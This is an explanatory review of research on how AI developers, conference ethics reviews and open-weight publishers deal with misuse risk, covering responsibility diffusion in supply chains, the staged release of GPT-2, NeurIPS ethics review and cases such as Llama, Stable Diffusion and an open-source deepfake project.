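Their reasons depended on where they worked in the supply chain, the sequence of teams and firms that AI software passes through before it reaches users. One person near the top compared the work to making machines that make pipe, which a customer then uses for gun barrels. This person saw no way to prevent the harm "because I didn't make the gun". Further down, an engineer who built translation demos expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Near the bottom, the technical lead at a virtual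 reality firm with defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that nobody needs to understand the inside of anyone else's. This makes sense for code, but the engineers applied the same thinking to the consequences of their work. Growth made this worse. One participant knew all his clients but expected to lose track of what they did once there were 10,000 of them. Some open-source contributors reject the idea of controlling use altogether, as Widder had also found in an earlier interview study of a deepfake project.

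Developers in the field have long tended to pass responsibility on to others. Those interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility with users. One who worked on healthcare was a partial exception and felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users. This supports Widder and Nafus's observation that harm seems more pressing to engineers who work closer to the people affected.

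Some developers also pass responsibility up the supply chain. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 developers who build software on models that others have trained. Eight relied on their model and workflow suppliers to follow good safety practice. In the hypothetical case, the audiobook company could assume that the voice model's makers had dealt with cloning, while the makers assumed that whoever built a product would. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment. Poor records make the problem worse because they leave it unclear who could fix the fault, even if everyone wanted to.

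### Raising it with the team

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what makes people feel free to criticise a project at a team meeting, a freedom they call a "license to critique". Companies rarely let outsiders watch sensitive discussions, so the researchers asked three corporate teams and one activist group, 16 people in all, to play a card game about what could go wrong with imaginary AI products. They then interviewed 15 of the players individually about how the game differed from discussions at work.

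The corporate players often described limits in terms of "scope". When a team calls a concern out of scope, it declines to discuss it or act on it without claiming it is false, so the person who raised it has nothing to argue against. One participant reported that engineers sometimes dismissed a problem as "an edge case, that's never going to happen". Another, a woman who had heard that she was "too negative at work", was trying to save her disagreements for the subjects she felt most strongly about. Participants spoke less freely in front of managers, and one woman without an engineering background doubted her own judgment when an engineer with 20 years at the company disagreed.

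The only corporate team that played with its manager said it could speak freely. It was a formal ethics team, so criticism was its job, and its experience may not apply to product teams. All four groups had discussed AI ethics together before, so they were probably more open than most.

A concern could get past the limits of scope if it was big enough to threaten the product. One participant said such problems became product questions rather than ethical ones. The engineer with the voicemail problem would therefore probably do better to predict an embarrassing news story than to talk about the victims. But this tactic works only for harms that are likely to be traced back to the company, and a scam victim usually doesn't know which program produced the voice.

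Important experience can also go unmentioned in ordinary meetings. During the game, a participant mentioned that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. His teammates had never heard this, although they built physical systems together and often talked about safety. Widder and colleagues think players spoke openly because the game had no consequences, so they doubt that such games change products directly. They think the games may still help people find allies for later arguments.

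### Who keeps the concern alive

In the earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, the person who made sure that concerns raised in meetings were followed up was typically a volunteer. Individual advocates started much of the work on fairness and documentation, and some developers discovered biases by chance or assessed them in casual conversations with colleagues. Since 2023, studies have more often found specialist jobs, routine tests and review committees. The specialist jobs are still few and often insecure, and the people who hold them commonly work beyond their formal role, which researchers link to burnout.

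A volunteer also takes a personal risk. Widder and colleagues cite a study by Madaio and others in which some workers feared that speaking up about fairness would harm their careers or get them "labeled a troublemaker". A checklist gave them some protection because they could present a concern as a required step. That protection covers only concerns on the list, and a fairness checklist may not include voice cloning.

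Appointing specialists solves part of this problem but can give everyone else a reason to stop thinking about it. One participant in the card game study said that such topics weren't his job because a committee and a designated teammate handled them. At the company that Nahar and colleagues observed, the governance team coached data scientists, explained the goals and followed up on progress, but the data scientists still did the minimum when their managers asked.

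The engineer may also be undecided. For *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) conducted 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023, and found that they felt morally ambivalent about their work and tried to address this ambivalence. Deng and colleagues describe the follow-up as covering the same 26 people in both years, and report that these developers thought others had come to treat AI ethics as more important. The interviews add detail to the survey finding that many researchers see both high risks and high benefits. Someone who sees both may raise a sincere concern and then accept a weak answer because they also want the product to succeed.

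Some ambivalent engineers resist quietly. Widder and Nafus spoke to a woman whose team had been asked by a client to track garment workers' movements. She had watched the client's videos of shifts that ran from six in the morning to nine at night. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they kept giving it low priority until the client withdrew. This stopped one project, but the employer never had to answer an objection and had no reason to refuse the next such client. Stalling a flagship product that executives ask about every week would also be much harder.

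### Testing and the launch meeting

Gao and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 86 practitioners, which gives the most direct comparison of how much practitioners worry about misuse with what they do about it. Malicious use of their software was rated very or extremely important by 87%, and irresponsible or unintended use by 81%. Respondents also rated how often they took various precautions, on a scale from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 (a critical priority). Safety testing averaged 2.94 for misuse and 3.22 for the model's own behaviour, such as harmful or unreliable output. Refining the system in response to problems averaged 2.98 for misuse and 3.24 for the model's own behaviour.

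These differences are statistically significant but moderate, and an average near 3 does not suggest neglect if people reported their habits accurately. The interviews suggest a larger weakness at the start of projects. Only three of the 18 developers described working out who would use their software and what would be sensitive for those users. A team that skips this step may never think to test a stranger's voicemail.

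Gao and colleagues also classified 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They found malicious use in 27.7% and irresponsible or unintended use in 30.9%, with overlap allowed between categories. They conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse. The comparison supports this only weakly, because other developers built the systems in the database, and a public database will contain many visible scams and few private problems with training data. The data do show that misuse makes up a large part of reported harm.

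By the launch meeting, acting on the engineer's discovery could delay the release. One of Widder and Nafus's participants had no time allocated for responsible AI in a normal week, and nobody senior had asked him to worry about it. Another didn't want ethical discussions to become a "bottleneck" when the company was already losing customers. Deng and colleagues report that in studies by Lancaster and others (2024) and Smith and others (2025), practitioners blamed superficial checks on unreasonable time limits. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral thesis on bias, Malone-Gawu (2025) likewise found that organisations put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection, though the thesis adds little evidence because it is based on nine interviews.

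The case for launching is also easier to quantify than the risks. A product manager can give the meeting a date, a budget and a number of waiting customers, but as one of Gao's interviewees put it, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." In the survey, 85% agreed that a lack of tests and benchmarks was a challenge. For *Artificial Intelligence and the ethics of navigating ambiguity*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 23 practitioners and observed another who worked in an industry AI lab. Bennett found that practitioners relied on rules of thumb and intuition to deal with uncertainty. Concerns based on intuition are easier to overrule than a failed test.

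Companies can change what they measure. Deng and colleagues mention recent studies in which some employees' performance targets had come to include good documentation of model evaluations, which kept people working on it even though it was laborious. A target for blocked cloning attempts might do the same at the audiobook company, if someone with authority set one.

The meeting could easily approve the launch without anyone deciding that fraud is acceptable. The engineer has reported the problem, the team lead has called it an edge case, the ethics specialist has reviewed a form that didn't mention it, and the product manager has seen no failed test. The company would then launch on time and list the random sentence as a later improvement. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of the conditions that prevent accountability for AI, describes how sharing responsibility among roles, teams and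 levels can leave nobody answerable for the outcome.

Widder and Nafus interviewed an engineer whose executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but learned of it from an announcement, and wished staff could have taken part in making it. Senior people can evidently stop profitable work when they want to, but here they did so without using what the engineers knew.

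### How far this applies to frontier companies

Few of these studies deal with frontier companies. Deng and colleagues note that most of the research up to August 2025 concerned conventional machine learning, and list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies researchers still need to study. Most of the research also concerns fairness and related issues rather than misuse. A biased hiring tool does harm when people use it as intended, and its developer can look for the bias in test data. Even a team that runs every standard test can miss misuse, because it depends on what strangers will try.

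Widder and Nafus found that engineers dealt most readily with problems that were already publicly known and that they could make into a self-contained task, such as narrow forms of bias and privacy. In ordinary firms, misuse is therefore probably easier to drop than bias. Frontier companies have created that kind of task for some severe misuse, with teams that test whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks and policies for acting on the results. An engineer who finds that a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen therefore has somewhere to take the concern. One who finds that it writes unusually persuasive scam messages may be in a similar position to the engineer at the audiobook company, because OpenAI's framework for severe harm, for example, was not designed for everyday fraud.

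Responsibility may also be passed on differently at frontier AI companies. Widder and Nafus were mainly interested in engineers outside the largest companies, which build and deploy their own products in-house. Staff at a frontier company that offers hosted access can't plausibly claim that their control ended at release, though developers who publish weights can make that claim far more truthfully. Even with hosted access, the company may expect businesses that build on its model to monitor their own users, while those businesses may trust the model's built-in safeguards, as Gao's interviewees trusted their suppliers.

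Ignorance of the risk is probably the explanation least likely to carry over to developers of powerful AI systems. The employees in Mills's 2026 report were alarmed about unreleased models, mostly because of problems of control, and did not need a vivid story to think about harm. The effects of rank and deadlines are more likely to carry over, because they come from working for an employer who controls pay, promotion and the launch date. Former employees of frontier companies have publicly described such pressures, but individual accounts can't establish how common the pressures are.

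*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) is one of the few studies to directly address these pressures at the leading companies. It compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concludes that competition can deprive ethical oversight of practical influence even while the formal structures remain. This is plausible and agrees with the interview research on smaller firms. But Frimpong interviewed no one and relied on governance documents, public statements and reports of controversies, which rarely record the concerns that a company handled well. And because all four companies face intense competition, the study has no comparison that could show whether competition weakened their oversight.

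Better evidence would require access that companies seldom grant. Many teams that Widder and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part because their work was sensitive, and frontier companies have more secrets to protect than most. The studies that do go ahead may be biased, but nobody knows in which direction overall. Companies that admit researchers may be unusually confident about their practices, which would make the industry look better than it is, but unhappy employees may be more willing to be interviewed, which would have the opposite effect.

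## Publication norms in the research community

Publication norms are researchers' shared expectations about what to publish, when to publish it, and what to withhold. AI researchers debate these norms in public, whereas companies usually discuss launches in private. Since 2020, the largest AI conferences have also put some of their expectations in writing. The norms have no legal force, so they affect a release only if colleagues can make the developer care about them.

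### The norm of openness

Machine learning researchers generally expect one another to share papers, code, data and models freely. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) give two reasons for this in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*. Sharing spreads the benefits of research to people who could not have done it themselves, and it lets other researchers check the results and build on them. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that planned to charge its readers, as a sign of how strongly researchers feel about sharing.

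Even before 2019, AI research was less open in practice than its norms suggested. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few labs always publish a complete running system, and that many leave out the models, data or code needed to reproduce the work easily, often for practical or commercial reasons. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) likewise attributed most withholding to intellectual property, and asked whether some AI research should go through a risk assessment before publication. Labs could therefore withhold models for business reasons with little controversy, but OpenAI caused a great deal of it in 2019 when it gave safety as its reason.

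### GPT-2, from February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the training code and data. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew others could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss the implications.

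According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), no major lab was known to have kept AI work secret on safety grounds before OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. Some researchers praised the decision, while others accused OpenAI of a publicity stunt because reporters had been able to try the full model and most researchers could not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, blamed this arrangement for headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

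Critics also thought the evidence of danger was weak. The EFF noted that OpenAI had published a list of general risks but nothing close to a rigorous assessment, and that outsiders could not do one without the model. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang (2019) pointed out that the unicorns in OpenAI's showcase story had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He saw nothing in the samples that a malicious user could use immediately.

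The third objection concerned openness. Hugh Zhang argued that researchers need the code to check extraordinary results, and that other labs might copy OpenAI and stop sharing. The EFF also worried that large companies, which already have commercial reasons to keep data and code private, might now have a respectable excuse to do so. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that the decision slowed researchers down "without actually having a real long-term safety impact".

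OpenAI's staff replied that they were not highly confident the model would do more good than harm, VentureBeat reported. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, pointed to social media, whose designers had not considered how their platforms might affect democracy. In May, OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters and adopted staged release as a policy, sharing the larger versions with selected partners in the meantime. Four universities and institutes eventually studied the model through these partnerships, which partly met the EFF's demand that academics have access.

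The version with 774 million parameters followed in August. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though it knew of no public release of a model of the full size. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. (A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would.)

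OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, nine months after announcing it. Readers in a Cornell study gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. But a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the lab thought too low to rely on alone.

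OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" of GPT-2. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the lab looked for misuse mainly by watching public forums with a history of disinformation and organised hate. People there discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage had prompted the discussion. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term attention hazard for the risk that research creates simply by pointing people towards a harmful idea, and OpenAI's warning seems to have created a little of that risk.

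The outcome did not settle the argument. With only one release and nothing to compare it with, nobody can tell whether GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing, the delay helped, or capable groups used the model where OpenAI could not see them. The complaint about publicity has held up best. The complaint that withholding was futile is harder to judge, because replication was clearly possible but nobody seems to have published a full-size copy for at least six months.

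### What the two sides disagreed about

Ovadya and Whittlestone published their paper in July 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the larger models, and identified four disagreements behind such disputes. One is about values, since some researchers consider openness a basic principle of science and object to any restriction. One principle in the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, supports restricting access when misuse is likely to endanger the public, while another would keep AI research "open and accessible to all".

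People also disagree about whether publishing or withholding is riskier. Publishing may help malicious users, but withholding may concentrate power in a few labs or cause needless panic. Some question whether restriction works if another group will soon build the same thing. People also differ on how soon much more dangerous models will arrive, and someone who expects them soon has a reason to practise careful release on a harmless model.

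OpenAI relied heavily on this last argument, saying that the field would eventually have to deal with publication norms whether or not OpenAI's own decision was correct. Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine learning research, rejected it and told Axios that it was too early to withhold any research. The argument for practice is reasonable, but if the first warnings look exaggerated, researchers may take later ones less seriously.

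Most of these disagreements are about facts, so evidence could in principle narrow them, but they have persisted. Participants in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) were still divided over whether openness is an end or a means, and whether it should be mandatory or conditional. A majority in favor of review before publication, like the one in the 2019 survey of researchers, can include people on both sides, because reviewing a model doesn't commit anyone to withholding it.

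### When publication helps defenders

Defenders of publication often borrowed an argument from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually helps people fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether this holds for AI.

Publishing research gives attackers little help if they would have made the discovery anyway or cannot understand or apply it. It most helps those who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Within a publication, insights help experts, code helps weaker programmers, and trained weights help anyone who cannot afford to train a model.

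Defenders gain from publication only if it tells them something new, if an effective defence exists, and if they can spread that defence cheaply. Software flaws generally meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Publishing flaws in locks helps defenders much less. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing how to enrich uranium helps defenders even less, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

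Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are harder to fix than software flaws because they exploit social habits. Criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, for example, exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Automatic detection might help, but it could mean monitoring calls and flagging innocent ones, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. The likely defenders are often large technology companies, which employ AI researchers and might have made the discovery without the publication.

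Hugh Zhang had argued nearly the opposite about GPT-2. In his view, technologies that deceive lose most of their power once everybody knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. This is plausible when people have time to question a photograph, but less convincing when a pensioner gets a call that seems to be from a grandson asking for bail money. Shevlane and Dafoe add that general distrust is itself harmful, because people may also stop believing true information.

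They tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security, but they leave out the other benefits of publishing. The balance also depends on the system. By their reasoning, a model that finds software flaws is a better candidate for openness than a voice cloner, as long as vendors can patch the flaws quickly enough.

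Shevlane and Dafoe's most contestable claim is that researchers should disregard the argument that somebody else will publish soon, and ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make. A marginal risk assessment, by contrast, counts only the risk that one release adds. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is the better one if colleagues are likely to follow a good example. Otherwise, a lab that withholds its model gives up the benefits of release and prevents very little misuse.

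### Lessons from computer security and biology

OpenAI had described its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Under that practice, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, waits for a patch, and then publishes. The EFF called the comparison useless for GPT-2 because there was no maker to warn, no patch to wait for and, in February, no date for full release. OpenAI later gave a timetable, which addressed only the last objection. One of two Brown University students who replicated GPT-2 used the same comparison to argue that the delay was too long, since security researchers often wait only about a month.

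Biologists have more formal arrangements. Laboratories classify microorganisms by risk level, using levels defined by bodies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and each level has its own precautions. A safety officer enforces the precautions, and outside auditors check compliance. Research on human subjects also needs approval from a review board, which can later suspend the work.

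| Field | Who reviews, and when | What can happen to someone who ignores the review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | The software's maker gets a private warning before publication, sometimes through a coordinating centre | Mostly criticism from peers |
| Biology and medicine | Safety officers, auditors and review boards examine work before and during the research | A board can stop the study, and funders can withhold money |
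| AI conferences | Ethics reviewers read papers that other reviewers have flagged, after submission | The conference can reject the paper |

Most of these controls apply to how biologists do their research, and their controls on publication are weaker. In 2011 a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave details out of two studies on how bird flu might spread between mammals, and the next year it supported publishing revised versions. Ovadya and Whittlestone also caution that people in a field may not consistently follow its procedures or benefit from them.

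AI research still lacks several things that make review workable in biology, most importantly an agreed field-wide scale of hazards and a body with the authority to set it. Review at the start of a project is also harder in AI, because researchers often build general abilities whose uses they cannot list in advance. Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe a "slow drip" problem, in which progress comes in many small steps and no single paper looks like the dangerous one.

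### Ethics review at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS required every author to include a statement of the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. It also introduced an ethics review. Ordinary reviewers could flag a paper, and the conference told VentureBeat that it would then need a positive assessment from reviewers with expertise in ethics.

Thirteen papers with strong technical reviews went through this ethics review. The conference rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the chairs approved the final version. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes these figures from the organisers and objects that outsiders could not tell which criteria led to the four rejections. It is therefore unclear how many of the rejections concerned misuse, since the reviewers were also looking for biased methods and problematic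 datasets.

NeurIPS softened its approach in 2021. It encouraged statements of negative impact but no longer required them, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, and it introduced a checklist. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes that year's ethics review as "educational, not prohibitive". Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The main programme rejected one on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted eight, all of which it eventually published.

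Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the flags were unreliable. In an experiment, two separate committees read the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. In about a quarter of the papers that two ethics reviewers read, one found an ethical issue and the other did not. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers on generating faces and voices that should have had an ethics review but hadn't, so a paper on voice cloning could have passed review without anyone asking about fraud.

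Later years were similar. NeurIPS (2022) confirmed ethical issues in 31 submissions, and the ethics chairs considered four of them severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, though other chairs made the final decision. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (Chen, Mackey and Poland, 2023) reports that reviewers flagged 502 papers, or 3.77%. Rejections were also rare at NAACL, a language technology conference, where *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) counts about 150 flagged papers and one rejection.

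Review may influence research even when few papers are rejected. Some authors told the NeurIPS chairs that the comments had helped them improve their papers, and others may have changed a project beforehand because they expected questions. But these committees would have been unlikely to stop an author who wanted to publish something open to misuse.

### What the rules require in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in 2023 that goes further on release than the impact statements did. Under the code, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards for controlled use, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct before they get access, although that agreement wouldn't stop someone who intends to commit fraud.

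NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* told reviewers to expect defences alongside any new method of attack, a rule taken from computer security. *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, from ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the main conferences on language technology, includes a sample review of a system that could reveal people's sexual orientation. The sample reviewer sees no way to make the system safe and concludes that the authors can at best promise not to release the model, data or code.

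NeurIPS continued ethics review in 2026 and kept much of it confidential. Hyland and Moss (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers*, explain that the conference does not publicly label flagged papers and that, once a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish its ethics reviews. This protects authors from unfair suspicion, but it also leaves researchers with few examples of where the limits are, which is a drawback in a process meant to educate.

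The conference has firmer penalties for misconduct in the review process. Under the main track handbook of NeurIPS (2026), authors who declare false conflicts of interest to influence who reviews their paper can have it rejected without review. The difference is understandable, since a false declaration is much easier to prove than future misuse, but it shows that the organisers can punish people when they agree on what counts as an offence.

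The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international professional society for computing, also has a Code of Ethics, whose current version dates from 2018. Members should avoid harm, analyse the risks of their systems thoroughly, and take extraordinary care with machine learning. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should keep reassessing it in use or not deploy it. They also have a duty to report signs of danger, if necessary outside the usual channels. These demands are stricter than anything at NeurIPS, and they formally cover company engineers as well as academics. But the ACM's heaviest penalty is loss of membership, and unlike a doctor who loses a licence, an expelled engineer can keep training and releasing models.

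### How a norm can bind without licences

Reviewers have power over people who need publications, such as doctoral students and academics seeking promotion, but very little over a company that announces a model on its own website, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Reviewers also act late, because authors may have put the code or weights online before any reviewer reads the paper.

In 2019, more developers followed others' example and voluntarily limited their releases. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first withheld the large versions of GROVER, a fake news generator they had built to study detection. Hugging Face held back a large conversational model, and AI21 Labs released only a version comparable to what was already public. Other researchers also persuaded Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, not to publish his own copy of GPT-2 as he had planned. In his *Addendum*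 (2019), Leahy thanked everyone who had engaged with him and said that releasing even a weak copy would undermine his message.

The two students at Brown drew the other conclusion and published their replication, partly to show how easy it was. Imitation is limited as a restraint because one group that declines to follow can undo much of what the others achieve. Leaks can do the same. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman. Openness also spreads by example. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build open language models and released GPT-J in 2021.

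The clearest test of reputational pressure involved a model based on GPT-J. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained GPT-J further on several years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist abuse. He called the result GPT-4chan, used bots running it to post thousands of messages on the board without telling its users, and put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download. Hundreds of researchers signed a public condemnation organised by Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford. They accepted that training a model on toxic text could have scientific value, for instance in detecting abuse, but objected to how Kilcher had deployed GPT-4chan.

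The signatories had no means of disciplining Kilcher. Hugging Face blocked access to the model, but people who had already downloaded it kept their copies. Kilcher's audience was on YouTube, where a scandal brings viewers, so professors' disapproval probably hurt him less than it would have hurt a junior academic. Public condemnation also requires a release that most researchers find plainly irresponsible. A voice model with many good uses and a few bad ones would be unlikely to attract hundreds of signatures.

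Hiring could in theory influence company staff, on whom conferences have little effect. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention job interviewers among the people who encourage or discourage kinds of research, but give no example of an employer rejecting a candidate over a careless release. The incentives may well favour release, since a widely used model is more impressive to an interviewer than an unreleased one. OpenAI did try to recruit people who also cared about policy, and ended its February 2019 announcement by inviting applications from anyone excited about building language models and "thinking through their policy implications".

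## Developers who publish model weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't filter what people do with the model or take it back. Most developers who publish weights accept that some users will do harm. They argue that the benefits outweigh the harm, or that withholding one model achieves little when similar ones are available. Several have still delayed or withheld models they thought too risky.

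### Why they publish

The oldest argument comes from the free software movement, which predates modern AI. The movement holds that anyone should be able to study a program, change it and run it for any purpose, and it calls the last of these rights Freedom 0. According to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil?* (2022), the Free Software Foundation opposes even licences that forbid the use of software in torture, because it thinks nobody could enforce them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, accepts that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too".

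EleutherAI, the volunteer group behind GPT-J, put more weight on scientific access. It argued in 2021 that outside researchers could not study the safety of large language models without having them, and that rich companies could build their own anyway. It later published Pythia, a family of models with snapshots saved throughout training, so that researchers could study how a model's abilities develop, which most companies' hosted access doesn't allow.

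Others distrust concentrated power. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, defended them in 2026 after Anthropic warned about Mythos. According to 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he argued that relying on one private company to decide the security of essential infrastructure "is not a tenable equilibrium".

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave several arguments for open models in a public letter in July 2024. He expected them to be safer because more people could examine them, and he thought large institutions with more computing power could keep small-scale criminals in check. He also wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, and that it did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform as it had on Apple's.

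National standing matters too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented its 2025 open models as an American foundation for others to use, built on democratic values. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also demanded security and controllability in the same speech.

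Developers who publish weights for different reasons respond differently to evidence of misuse. Those committed to Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, have already accepted that some people will misuse the software, so another example does little to change their view. Developers who want scientific access might settle for releasing a smaller model or limiting access to researchers. Commercial support is probably the least stable, since a company that gives a model away to weaken its rivals may stop once it has a model worth selling. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

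### Stable Diffusion and Llama

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 under a licence that banned uses such as exploiting children and spreading disinformation. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, said it was up to users whether they behaved ethically and legally. That November the company released version 2.0, trained on data from which it had filtered explicit images. Many users complained and kept using the older versions, which Stability could no longer withdraw.

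Meta started more cautiously. In February 2023 it offered the first Llama model to researchers case by case, but within about a week someone had posted the weights on 4chan. That July, Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its rules of use, though it could do little to enforce those rules against people outside its reach. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

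Meta published tests for misuse. For Llama 3, it asked volunteers to plan fictional chemical and biological attacks, some with the model and some with only the internet, and found that the model gave no significant advantage. The comparison directly measured marginal risk, but the result applies only to that model and those volunteers. In 2025 Meta adopted a safety framework under which it would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic attack, unless it could first reduce the risk.

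### Inside a deepfake project

Company statements reveal little about how individual developers justify their work to themselves. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 11 people involved in an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. The interviewees included leaders, contributors, moderators and users. All were men, most were from the United States and Europe, and their median time in the project was two years.

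The misuse was common. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which 96% of deepfakes online were nonconsensual pornography. The project's leaders opposed this use and said so on its public page, but they kept improving the software.

Their explanation centred on the project's licence, which lets anyone use the code for any purpose. One leader said of misuse that "we can't do anything about that", though he had helped to choose the licence. By the time of the interviews, the licence was practically impossible to change, because many anonymous contributors would have had to consent. One moderator thought that abandoning open source would "kill the project".

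Many participants also thought deepfakes were inevitable. They said people would use another project if theirs closed, and one leader said the technology would have arrived without him. Others compared the software to paint or Photoshop and held users responsible for what they made with it. Some expected wider use to reduce the harm by teaching people not to trust videos, while others thought their fakes were too unconvincing to fool anyone. The last two arguments are hard to reconcile, and the leaders were working to make the fakes more realistic.

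The developers accepted some limits. They banned people who asked for help with pornography, refused to discuss such content in their forums, and adopted a code of conduct. Refusing help is a real obstacle when software is difficult to use. Reputation seems to have mattered as much as conscience. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosted the code, had put it behind a login page. One leader said the public statements were a response to this.

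The project's leaders discussed a filter against pornographic images and a watermark to mark videos as fake, but rejected both because they thought users would remove them. They also feared that a filter would lead someone to "fork" the project, meaning copy the code and develop it separately, and that users would move to a version with no ethical rules. One participant disagreed, saying that most people who wanted to make such pornography weren't interested in how the software worked, so a filter would stop many of them even if good programmers could remove it.

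He was probably right, because a safeguard may still stop amateurs who won't put in much effort, even if a determined expert can remove it. The leaders relied on the same reasoning when they refused technical support. But one of them also admitted that he overlooked signs of pornographic use in crash reports because the reports helped him fix bugs.

Widder and colleagues chose this project because its members were unusually willing to discuss ethics, so the project's limits may be stricter than those of similar projects. With 11 volunteers, the study can't show how common these views are, but it does show that developers can sincerely disapprove of a use and continue to make it easier.

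### Mistral, Amazon and the Chinese developers

The French company Mistral released its first model in September 2023 by posting a download link, and noted that the version tuned to follow instructions had no moderation mechanisms. It presented open models as a defence against censorship and control of AI by a few firms. Mistral has since become a large commercial developer, and in 2025 it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks. But *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed twelve developers with published safety policies. The list included Meta and Amazon but not Mistral or any Chinese company.

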